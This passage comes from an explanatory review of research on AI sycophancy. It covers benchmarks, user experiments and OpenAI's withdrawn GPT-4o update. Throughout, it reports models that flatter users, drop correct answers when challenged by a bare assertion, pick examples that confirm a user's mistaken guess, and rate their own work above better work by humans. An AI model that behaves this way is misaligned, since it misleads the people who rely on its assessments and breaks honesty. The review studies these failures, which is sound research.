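|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side judging | 31.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 1.5 |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 1.5 |
| Rebuttal with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 1.9 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 1.5 |
| A brief casual objection | 38.1% | 58.8% | 1.5 |
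| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 1.2 |

As with an assessor's praise, the ratio is the factor by which a model's concession should multiply the odds that the user is right. A concession to "The answer should be C" should hardly change those odds. The models conceded to that sentence, which contains no argument, 84.5% of the time, more often than they conceded to a full argument.

The models also responded to reasons. They accepted a rebuttal more often when it included more of the reasoning, and in a sample of 319 disputes, another model scored the successful rebuttals as slightly better argued than the answers they replaced. So not every changed answer in the table is a fault.

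Kim and Khashabi subtract the first column from the second to get a net correction rate. It was highest for side-by-side judging, at 24.6 points, compared with 17.1 for the flat assertion. They therefore advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the dispute as a comparison.

The even split between right and wrong first answers makes all these challenges look more useful than they would usually be. If a model's first answer were right in 80% of disputes and the rates in the table still held, "The answer should be C" would cut its accuracy from 80% to about 38%, and side-by-side judging would cut it to about 66%. A user with no particular reason to doubt a strong model would do better not to challenge its answer.

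### Statements, questions and hints

Users also reveal in their first message what they hope to hear. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of that message matters. They used 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They also rewrote each question in ten ways, asserting or denying the claim as a plain statement, a belief or a firm conviction. The beliefs and convictions were attributed to either "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times. Two models then graded every response for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults, on a scale from 0 to 15.

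Responses to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and responses to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. In the fitted model, replacing a question with one of the matching assertions multiplied the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 34. Presenting a plain statement as a belief multiplied the odds by a further 2.4, but strengthening the belief to a conviction raised them by only about another 10%. Writing "I" instead of "the user" multiplied the odds by about 1.25.

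The effect of asking a question is probably smaller than it looks, because part of the gap comes from the grading scale. A question gives the model no opinion to agree with, so a response can hardly show excessive agreement or avoid a disagreement. The differences between statements, beliefs and convictions don't have this problem, but they are much smaller. The claims were also chosen to be debatable, so agreeing with them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

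Dubois and colleagues then tried to use the effect as a remedy. When they told a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering, the odds of a higher score fell by a factor of about 2.6. The odds fell by a factor of 5.4 when a separate model rewrote the statement and the answering model saw only the question. Telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced them by a factor of only 1.9. These gains have the same weakness as the original comparison, but users can easily apply the remedy themselves. The baker can ask how long subscribers to a bread scheme usually stay, instead of saying that they will stay for two years.

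For the same responses, the odds of a higher sycophancy score were systematically greater, by a factor of about four, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader than with GPT-5. Scores differed more between the graders than between plain statements and firm convictions. Comparisons within the study are still fair because both models graded every response, but a sycophancy score from one grader means little when compared with a score from another.

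In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) allowed only yes or no answers, which removed the need for graders. The study asked 106 models, including several released in the second half of 2026, about 20 personal choices, from naming a cat to accepting a job. Each choice had two defensible options. The neutral version of one question was "Is Luna the better choice?", and another version was "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh always asked about both options, so that any preference a model had for one of them cancelled out.

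In most model families, adding "right?" raised agreement in older models but lowered it in newer ones. The effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from +4 in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Agreement fell by only 9 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3 in Grok 4.7, and the effect never reversed in DeepSeek's models.

Newer models apparently resist a particular phrase rather than the preference behind it. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often than in the neutral version when the user added "right?", but 48 points more often when the user had settled on the name ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"). This second wording raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. Parikh points out that if developers had trained against requests worded like the first, a test that used only that wording would suggest the problem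 was solved, while the models still gave way to other wordings.

A model that becomes 39 points less likely to approve when the user says "right?" is also a flawed assessor. The word is no reason to think less of Luna, so the user's manner is still affecting the model's verdict. A benchmark that only counted agreement would record this change as an improvement.

The size of the effect depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. The word "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?" The average fall was 1 point when the prompts named both cats and 17 points when they asked "Should I go with Luna?", where both old and new models agreed less often. Models answered yes to the three neutral questions 48%, 31% and 71% of the time, respectively, because a model can approve of a name without ranking it above another.

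Parikh found that tentative users got more agreement than confident ones. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got a yes 27 points more often than the version with "right?" This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues, who found more sycophancy towards users who sounded certain. The results differ partly because "maybe" makes a weaker claim, which a model can accept for both names. Both studies found that a model is more likely to side with users who state a commitment outright.

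Parikh also ran the questions on successive checkpoints from four open training projects. No checkpoint showed any resistance to "right?". In all four projects, the preference for tentative users appeared only after the models had been trained beyond predicting text. This fits the earlier evidence that such habits can appear after pretraining, but the results can't show which part of the commercial companies' training produced the resistance.

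### What the model already knows about the user

In the tests described so far, the models had no access to earlier conversations with the user. Many assistants now draw on such conversations, which give them far more information about what a user would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been blamed by readers. A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the writer had done something wrong.

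The table shows how often this happened when the prompt included no history, and the estimated change in percentage points when it included either a student's full conversations or a short profile that a model wrote from those conversations.

| Model | No history | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
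| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A profile contains less information than the conversations it summarises, yet it had a much larger effect on three models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Knowledge of the user can't be the only cause, because unrelated conversations of the same length, which contained no information about the student, raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

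Ten stories are a narrow basis for these estimates, and the GPT-4o judge matched the majority of three human labellers only 81.5% of the time. The researchers also discarded 38% of the student histories for Llama 4 Scout because the model answered them with gibberish. GPT-5.1's results are encouraging because they show that a model can have a user's history without becoming more agreeable. But a baker who has discussed the bakery with an assistant for months may get a kinder verdict than a stranger would. The baker could check by submitting the plan again with the memory switched off.

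### Verdicts that vary with quality

A model could pass every test described so far by giving everyone the same praise, so researchers also need to vary the quality of the work. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used right and wrong answers to problems in mathematics, chemistry and economics, along with moral arguments with scores from an existing benchmark. It also included grand but empty statements such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Each contribution came from a user with a stated or implied background, because praise that suits a five-year-old's sum would be excessive for an engineer's.

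For each response, they calculated

excess praise = max(0, P − W),

where P is the total strength of the praise in the response and W is the amount that the contribution deserves. W rises with the quality of the work and falls with the ability expected of that user. To set the scale, two of the researchers read 1,000 responses and marked whether the praise was excessive, and the team fitted W to their judgements. The full score adds up the excess for praise of the person, of their effort and of the work itself.

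By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. The rate varied widely by subject. Claude's was 0.3% in chemistry and 1.3% in economics, but 41.9% for moral arguments, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. The models overpraised much more often when the quality of an answer was a matter of judgement than when it was plainly right or wrong. Reviewing a business plan or a draft chapter is more like assessing a moral argument than a chemistry answer. The models usually overpraised the work rather than the person, most often by calling an ordinary remark insightful.

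Praise still carried some information. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the responses into ten groups by how much praise was deserved, and GPT-5.4's average praise rose from 0.43 in the lowest group to 1.87 in the highest. Deserved praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12 over the same groups, which they take as a sign that models compress their praise into a narrow band. But the figure of 8.12 shouldn't be taken literally. Once W is greater than any praise a model gives, raising it further doesn't change the formula's result, so the researchers' labels can't determine how large W should be. The groups also reflect the user's expected ability, not just the quality of the work.

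Adding "What do you think?" to the same contribution raised the rate of excessive praise from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B. Anyone who wants an assessment has to ask for one somehow, so the rates without the question may understate how often models overpraise when used as assessors.

The formula ignores praise that falls short of what the work deserves. A model that never praised anybody would have no excess praise, so a developer who trained against this score could end up with a merely cold assistant. A fairer score would also penalise a model for withholding praise from good work.

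The study also gives a reason to distrust general-purpose AI judges. Vennemeyer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the whole conversation and asked it to rate the sycophancy. Given one response that the researchers had marked as excessive and one that they hadn't, GPT-5.4 ranked them correctly about 70% of the time (guessing would get 50%). The formula was right 92% of the time. It was trained on the same researchers' labels, but its accuracy was still 84% against the judgements of two experienced schoolteachers who had never seen it. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the remaining errors probably reflect real disagreement about how much praise is too much.

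These results can't be turned into the odds used earlier to measure how informative praise is. Sharma and colleagues varied the user's stake in a text without tracking its quality, and Vennemeyer's tests varied the quality of work that always belonged to the user. A test that varied both would submit good and bad plans, presenting each once as the user's own and once as someone else's. It would show whether ownership mainly raises the verdicts on bad plans, which would make praise less informative, or raises all verdicts by about the same amount, which a reader could allow for.

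### When the model is the author

An assistant may have a stake in a verdict even when the user does not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch holds the results to the standard it expects from people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two newer releases, met the employee standard. In research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

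This bias differs from sycophancy because it doesn't require a user who hopes for a particular answer, but it still prevents a third-party assessment. If the baker asks an assistant to compare a plan the assistant drafted with one from an accountant, the assistant is judging its own work against someone else's.

Besides favouritism, another possible cause is missing knowledge. A model that doesn't know enough to write the better plan may not know enough to recognise it either. Kim and Khashabi's results fit this explanation, since models that had answered wrongly still rejected the right answer in about 44% of cases when they saw the two side by side. Hiding who wrote each plan might reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't supply missing knowledge. Asking a different model might help with both problems, unless the two models have the same gaps in knowledge.

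### Clear bad news and honest confidence

Even a correct assessment is of little use if it isn't clear. Cheng and colleagues compared models' responses to 3,027 requests for advice with human responses. The models avoided clear guidance in 84% of cases, compared with 21% for people. They accepted the user's framing in 88% of cases, compared with 60% for people, and offered emotional validation in 72%, compared with 22%. On a separate set of 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the writer, GPT-4o avoided clear guidance 87 percentage points more often than the top-voted human comments, and GPT-5 did so 25 points more often.

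Reddit commenters are a questionable standard for honest advice. The forum's voters may reward bluntness, and its moral views are mostly Western and American, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The models are much gentler than these commenters, but a good assessor might be too. The team had no human responses to short statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, so it treated accepting half of the assumptions as normal, and a different baseline would change every model's score.

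Asking models to be less gentle gave erratic results. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped softening their responses even where some kindness was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" did little to help them judge when that was. With that wording, GPT-4o accepted the user's framing 58 points less often than people did on the requests for advice, but validated the user 71 points more often. Such an assistant would challenge the premises of a baker's sound plan while still offering plenty of sympathy.

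Different benchmarks can also rank the same models in opposite orders. In ELEPHANT, Gemini was the least sycophantic model and GPT-4o was among the more sycophantic ones. Fanous and colleagues had found the reverse in 2025 with SycEval, which tests whether models abandon their answers when challenged. Both results may be right, because a model can hold firm on facts and still be reluctant to criticise a person. The order changes even within ELEPHANT. Of the 11 models, GPT-5 gave the clearest guidance on requests for advice but was the most likely to accept a doubtful assumption in a short statement. A single sycophancy score is therefore a poor way to choose a reviewer for a business plan.

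Models may also leave a false premise uncorrected when they have the knowledge to correct it. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to analyze 15 famous poems, each credited to the wrong poet. All five could name the real poet when asked, but their analyses frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting it. In the bakery plan, the equivalent would be a model that reviews the pricing carefully but never mentions the two-year assumption, even though it would have called the assumption unrealistic if the baker had asked.

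Stated confidence did little to identify reliable answers. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often dropped correct answers after a challenge, even when they had said they were highly confident. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but newer tests still concentrate on whether a model agrees with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list "certainty matching" as a form of sycophancy, in which a response bases its confidence on the user's instead of on the evidence. Dubois and colleagues varied how certain the user sounded, but graded the responses for agreement and flattery rather than for confidence. Their results can't show whether plans that a model calls 80% likely to fail actually fail 80% of the time.

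## Experiments with people who take the advice

Testing a model's responses shows what it would tell the baker, but not whether the baker would believe it. Flattery might do little harm if people discounted it, as they often do with a shop assistant's compliments. Researchers have therefore given some people agreeable advice and others critical or neutral advice, and compared what the groups then believed and did.

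### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Some of the team also built ELEPHANT.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. In one post, the writer had announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit readers had blamed all four writers, but GPT-4o had said they were not at fault. Each participant read either GPT-4o's reassuring response or a critical one based on a Reddit commenter's arguments.

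In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They instructed both versions to be polite and empathic.

The table shows the estimated effect of affirming advice compared with critical advice. The scales run from 1 to 7, except the trust scales, which run from 0 to 7.

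| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief in having been right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to make amends** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| **Rated quality of the advice** | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| **Trust in the adviser's ability** | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| **Trust in the adviser's morals** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
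| **Intention to return** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, affirming advice raised their average rating of how right they had been by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%. Willingness is only a stated intention, but participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of people who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received affirming advice.

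The first experiment also tested whether a neutral tone would protect people. GPT-4o rewrote each response in the voice of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", while keeping the content the same. The friendly and plain versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's belief that they had been right or on their willingness to make amends. A baker who tells an assistant to drop the compliments therefore gains little if its verdict stays the same.

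These experiments compare two slanted advisers, an affirming assistant and a critical one that condemned users whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral adviser, partly because people often read neutral responses as affirming, and no group without advice. They also deliberately looked for real conflicts in which either side might be right. The results therefore can't show whether affirmation made people too sure of themselves or criticism made them too contrite. The imagined conflicts do have a standard of right and wrong, but it comes from the verdicts of a Reddit forum.

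### Examples chosen to fit a guess

An adviser can also mislead people by choosing which true facts to share. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a puzzle adapted from one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. A natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two", but in this version the rule was only that all three numbers are even. The example 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the true rule, so it doesn't help people choose between them, whereas 14-2-30 fits only the true rule and shows that the guess is too narrow.

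Some invented figures show how fitting examples can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6, someone gives the narrow rule a 60% chance and the broad rule 40%. Suppose also that one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. The person guesses the narrow rule, and a chatbot offers 8-10-12. If the person believes that the chatbot drew this example at random from the true rule, an example that goes up by two was certain under the narrow rule but had only a 10% chance under the broad one. The chance of the narrow rule therefore rises to

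0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 94%.

A second such example raises the chance above 99%. But the chatbot chose the examples to fit the guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so it should have stayed at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that a whole population of such people learns nothing on average. They assume that people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If d₀ is the original evidence and d₁ is an example tailored to the guess, the average belief in any hypothesis h is the same before and after:

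E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

In the invented case, 60 people out of 100 guess the narrow rule and see an example that fits it. The other 40 guess the broad rule and see random even numbers, which happen to go up by two for 4 of them. The 64 people who saw numbers going up by two are then 94% sure of the narrow rule, and the other 36 have ruled it out, so the average confidence in it is 60%. The group is no nearer the truth, but everyone in it is surer of one rule or the other. The mistaken assumption that the examples don't depend on the guess is enough to cause this, even without vanity or wishful thinking. If the chatbot drew its examples from the true rule instead, a rational person would eventually find that rule.

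To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people attempt the puzzle with GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The table gives the results for four of the five groups.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
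| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified model found the rule about as rarely as those whose model was told to confirm every guess. People who saw random examples found it five times as often as users of the unmodified model. In the fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise didn't make discovery rarer than it was with the unmodified model.

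The default model may not have been responding to people's guesses, since 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6 anyway. Batista and Griffiths list following instructions and keeping the conversation coherent as possible causes alongside preference training. The difference in discovery between fitting and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. Also, 16% of the people who saw random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting ones, so the confidence figures may be somewhat distorted.

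The mechanism also applies to the bakery. If the baker says that subscribers stay for two years and asks about similar businesses, an assistant could respond with three true stories of loyal customers. But the baker would learn more from three subscription schemes picked at random, including any that had failed.

Political opinions may respond similarly. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied four polarised issues in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that work, and that attitudes sometimes shifted only with versions made explicitly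 sycophantic or anti-sycophantic.

### Comparisons with neutral advice and no advice

The strongest evidence against the more alarming conclusions is Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, which included decisions made without advice. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning and then made a final choice, sometimes after a short conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

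The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning. Without advice, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by about one standard deviation. Advice reduced this gap by about a fifth, whereas 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. On tasks with a right answer, advice also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

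A likely explanation is that people who lean one way have often overlooked arguments for the other, so they learn something new even when only a minority of the arguments oppose their view. When the researchers told the chatbot to make users feel confident in their leaning, the share of its considerations that supported that leaning rose to 77%, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no advice. On tasks with a right answer, this version tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary one but made people more certain of their answers. The extra sycophancy thus removed most of the benefit of advice, but it didn't make people's choices more extreme than if they had decided alone.

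Rathje and colleagues separate validation from one-sided facts, and Conlon and Schwardmann's data suggest that the choice of facts matters more than validation. In those data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's final choices better than the chatbot's level of agreement with them did, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

These results may not carry over fully to the baker. The conversations lasted about three minutes, and few people have much pride invested in a tax estimate. The researchers acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where someone's identity or ego is at stake. For many of the tasks, the chatbot could draw on well-understood principles, but it may have no useful facts to counter the baker's view of how long subscribers will stay.

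Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. The main exception is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that unearned support could do harm.

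Several feared effects did not appear. Users of the sycophantic AI were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble than users of the neutral one. They also did not rate themselves more favourably than the average person, which conflicts with the inflated self-ratings in Rathje's work. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a conflict blamed the other person no more, and were no less willing to see their side, than those who talked to a neutral AI.

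The additional experiment suggests that some of the large differences Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical adviser rather than the affirming one. It is not a strict replication, because blaming somebody else is different from believing oneself to be right.

Other changes did appear over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as close friends and family, although they spent no less time with other people. They also reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice.

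Participants felt better and more understood after each supportive conversation, and a person in distress may reasonably want that more than a verdict. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that the supportive version had no advantage over the others in emotional well-being across the three weeks.

### Whether people can tell

People could protect themselves from a flattering adviser if they recognised one. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 students new to machine learning tried to fix two faulty models, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each model. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them, but the two behaved similarly when a student had made no mistake.

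The students performed significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% with the correcting one. Yet they rated both as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. Novices have no obvious way to tell whether a chatbot that agrees with them is endorsing a mistaken idea or confirming a correct one.

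The two chatbots differed more than ordinary assistants would. A separate model used the solutions to identify each student's misconceptions and told both chatbots about them, so the correcting chatbot had more information than an ordinary assistant would. The endorsing chatbot supported errors that the underlying model would normally have corrected. With only 24 participants, the equal average ratings also don't rule out a modest preference for one chatbot.

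The conversations about real conflicts provide larger but less direct evidence. In the preprint of the *Science* paper, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched participants' written reflections for descriptions of the AI as objective or unbiased. They found them in 7% of reflections on the affirming assistant and 8% of those on the critical one. This count leaves out anyone who thought the AI was objective but didn't write it down. In the experiment that varied the apparent source, affirming advice had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective, although some may have thought so because it agreed with them.

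People can recognise agreement when asked about it directly. At the end of the three-week study, participants described the sycophantic AI as more validating and less challenging than the alternatives. But people can recognise agreement without knowing whether it is deserved. General wariness may not help much either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice affected people who named flattery or sycophancy as a major drawback of AI about as much as it affected everybody else.

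### Friends, strangers and paid advisers

Human advisers flatter too, so models should be compared with the advice people would otherwise get. The abstract of the *Science* paper reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this figure must be in percentage points. People affirmed 39% of actions, while the counts in the preprint give an average of 87% for the models on requests for advice, with individual models ranging from 77% to 94%. That is a difference of about 48 percentage points, whereas a relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58%. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

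These rates include only responses that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, and most responses did neither. Across all responses, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time on average, compared with about 12% for people, but two of the 11 models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, were no more affirming than people.

The people in this comparison were mostly strangers whose comments were popular on Reddit. Only 39 of the 3,027 requests had answers from professional advice columnists. The comparison therefore can't show that models flatter more than friends or paid consultants, who have more reason to please. The polluting plants in Gujarat, for example, easily found auditors who would give them favorable reports.

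People also don't go to friends mainly for a detached opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want when discussing a personal problem. Respondents valued emotional support and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. Because people expect kindness from a friend, it is easier to interpret than an AI's. A friend may also have met the other person in the quarrel, whereas an AI usually has only the user's account.

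Flattery seems to influence people about equally whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all of it. Participants who thought a person had written the advice trusted the writer more and rated the advice more highly. But the label did not significantly affect how much affirming advice changed their judgement, so telling people that an AI wrote the advice is unlikely to protect them from flattery.

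### What people's ratings can establish

Preference training uses ratings much like the ones these studies collected. Across the three experiments on conflicts, people rated affirming advice as better than critical advice and trusted the affirming adviser more. If developers trained a model on those ratings, it would learn to affirm people in conflicts, including those who were in the wrong. But the critical adviser wasn't honest either, so these ratings don't show how people would compare flattery with a fair assessment.

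*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) came closer to that comparison. It tested an unchanged GPT-5.4-mini and three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people each received feedback from one version on emails they had written. The researchers also tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a different answer. The objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the unchanged version 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

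People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the unchanged one. They rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the unchanged one. They therefore marked down the version that was most accurate under pressure, but did not detectably mark down the one that almost always gave way. However, participants never saw the factual test and the policy questions had no agreed answers, so they could reasonably object to an assistant's manner without knowing how accurate it was.

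Of these experiments, the email task comes closest to assessing somebody's own work. Naveed and Fain found that flattering feedback made no significant difference to the quality of the final emails, as graded by another model. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A short complaint about headphones is also less likely than a business plan to have a serious hidden flaw.

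In other experiments, people didn't always prefer more flattery to less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When 500 people in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. Some people evidently want criticism, and those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

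Ratings can be used to certify honesty only if people reliably rate honest advisers higher than misleading ones. Suppose users approve of 70% of honest reviews and 75% of flattering ones. An approval would then multiply the odds that a review is honest rather than flattering by 70/75, or about 0.93, so it would be very weak evidence against honesty. Collecting more ratings would measure users' preference for flattery more precisely but wouldn't make them prefer honesty.

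Replacing users with independent raters might help less than the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues suggests. In the experiments on conflicts, affirmation raised the rated quality of advice by 0.46 points when people discussed their own lives, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when others imagined somebody else's situation. The comparison is imperfect because the first group had a conversation while the others read a single response, and people imagining a conflict may still take the writer's side. But the results don't suggest that a real stake makes people favour affirmation more.

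Developers could also ask raters which adviser is the most objective and train on those answers, since people might choose a different adviser as the most pleasant to talk to. This would help only if raters could recognise objectivity in the case before them. The students who were debugging models gave the same reliability score to the chatbot that endorsed their errors and the one that corrected them.

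## Observation of systems in use

In April 2025, OpenAI followed users' ratings over its own testers' impressions when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes involving user feedback, the assistant's memory and more recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

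Invented figures show how a small change in weighting could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response 1 point below a candid one, while users' ratings score it 3 points above. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the combined reward gap is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, and training reduces flattery. If they carry 30%, the gap is +0.2, and training increases it. With β = 4, a model that starts with 20% flattering responses would end with about 10% in the first case and 36% in the second.

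OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't explicitly on their list of things to test.

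The company launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said the launch was the wrong decision. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was giving more weight to automated evaluations and A/B tests than to its testers' judgment.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. One user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

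The timing is good evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI introduced the changes together, withdrew them together and published no comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs-up signal. Its explanations also differ in emphasis. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, then blamed the combination of changes and added that memory sometimes made the problem worse. The ratings are a plausible cause, and the theory of reward gaps explains how they could have had this effect, but this case doesn't prove that they did.

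The episode is more informative about detection. Users' approval in a small test supported the release, but user feedback also helped expose the problem within two days. One reason may be that people can like a single response and still be unhappy with an assistant after a weekend of constant praise. Scale may also have mattered, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and even a small proportion of unhappy users would have produced many complaints.

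### Sycophancy scores after GPT-4o

OpenAI added sycophancy to its release checks and published the results for its next major model in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On fixed conversations resembling real ones, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic responses 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users than GPT-4o did.

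The live result is more persuasive because it comes from a random sample of the responses people received. But the card gives only the relative reduction, and a 75% reduction could mean a drop from 20% of responses to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%.

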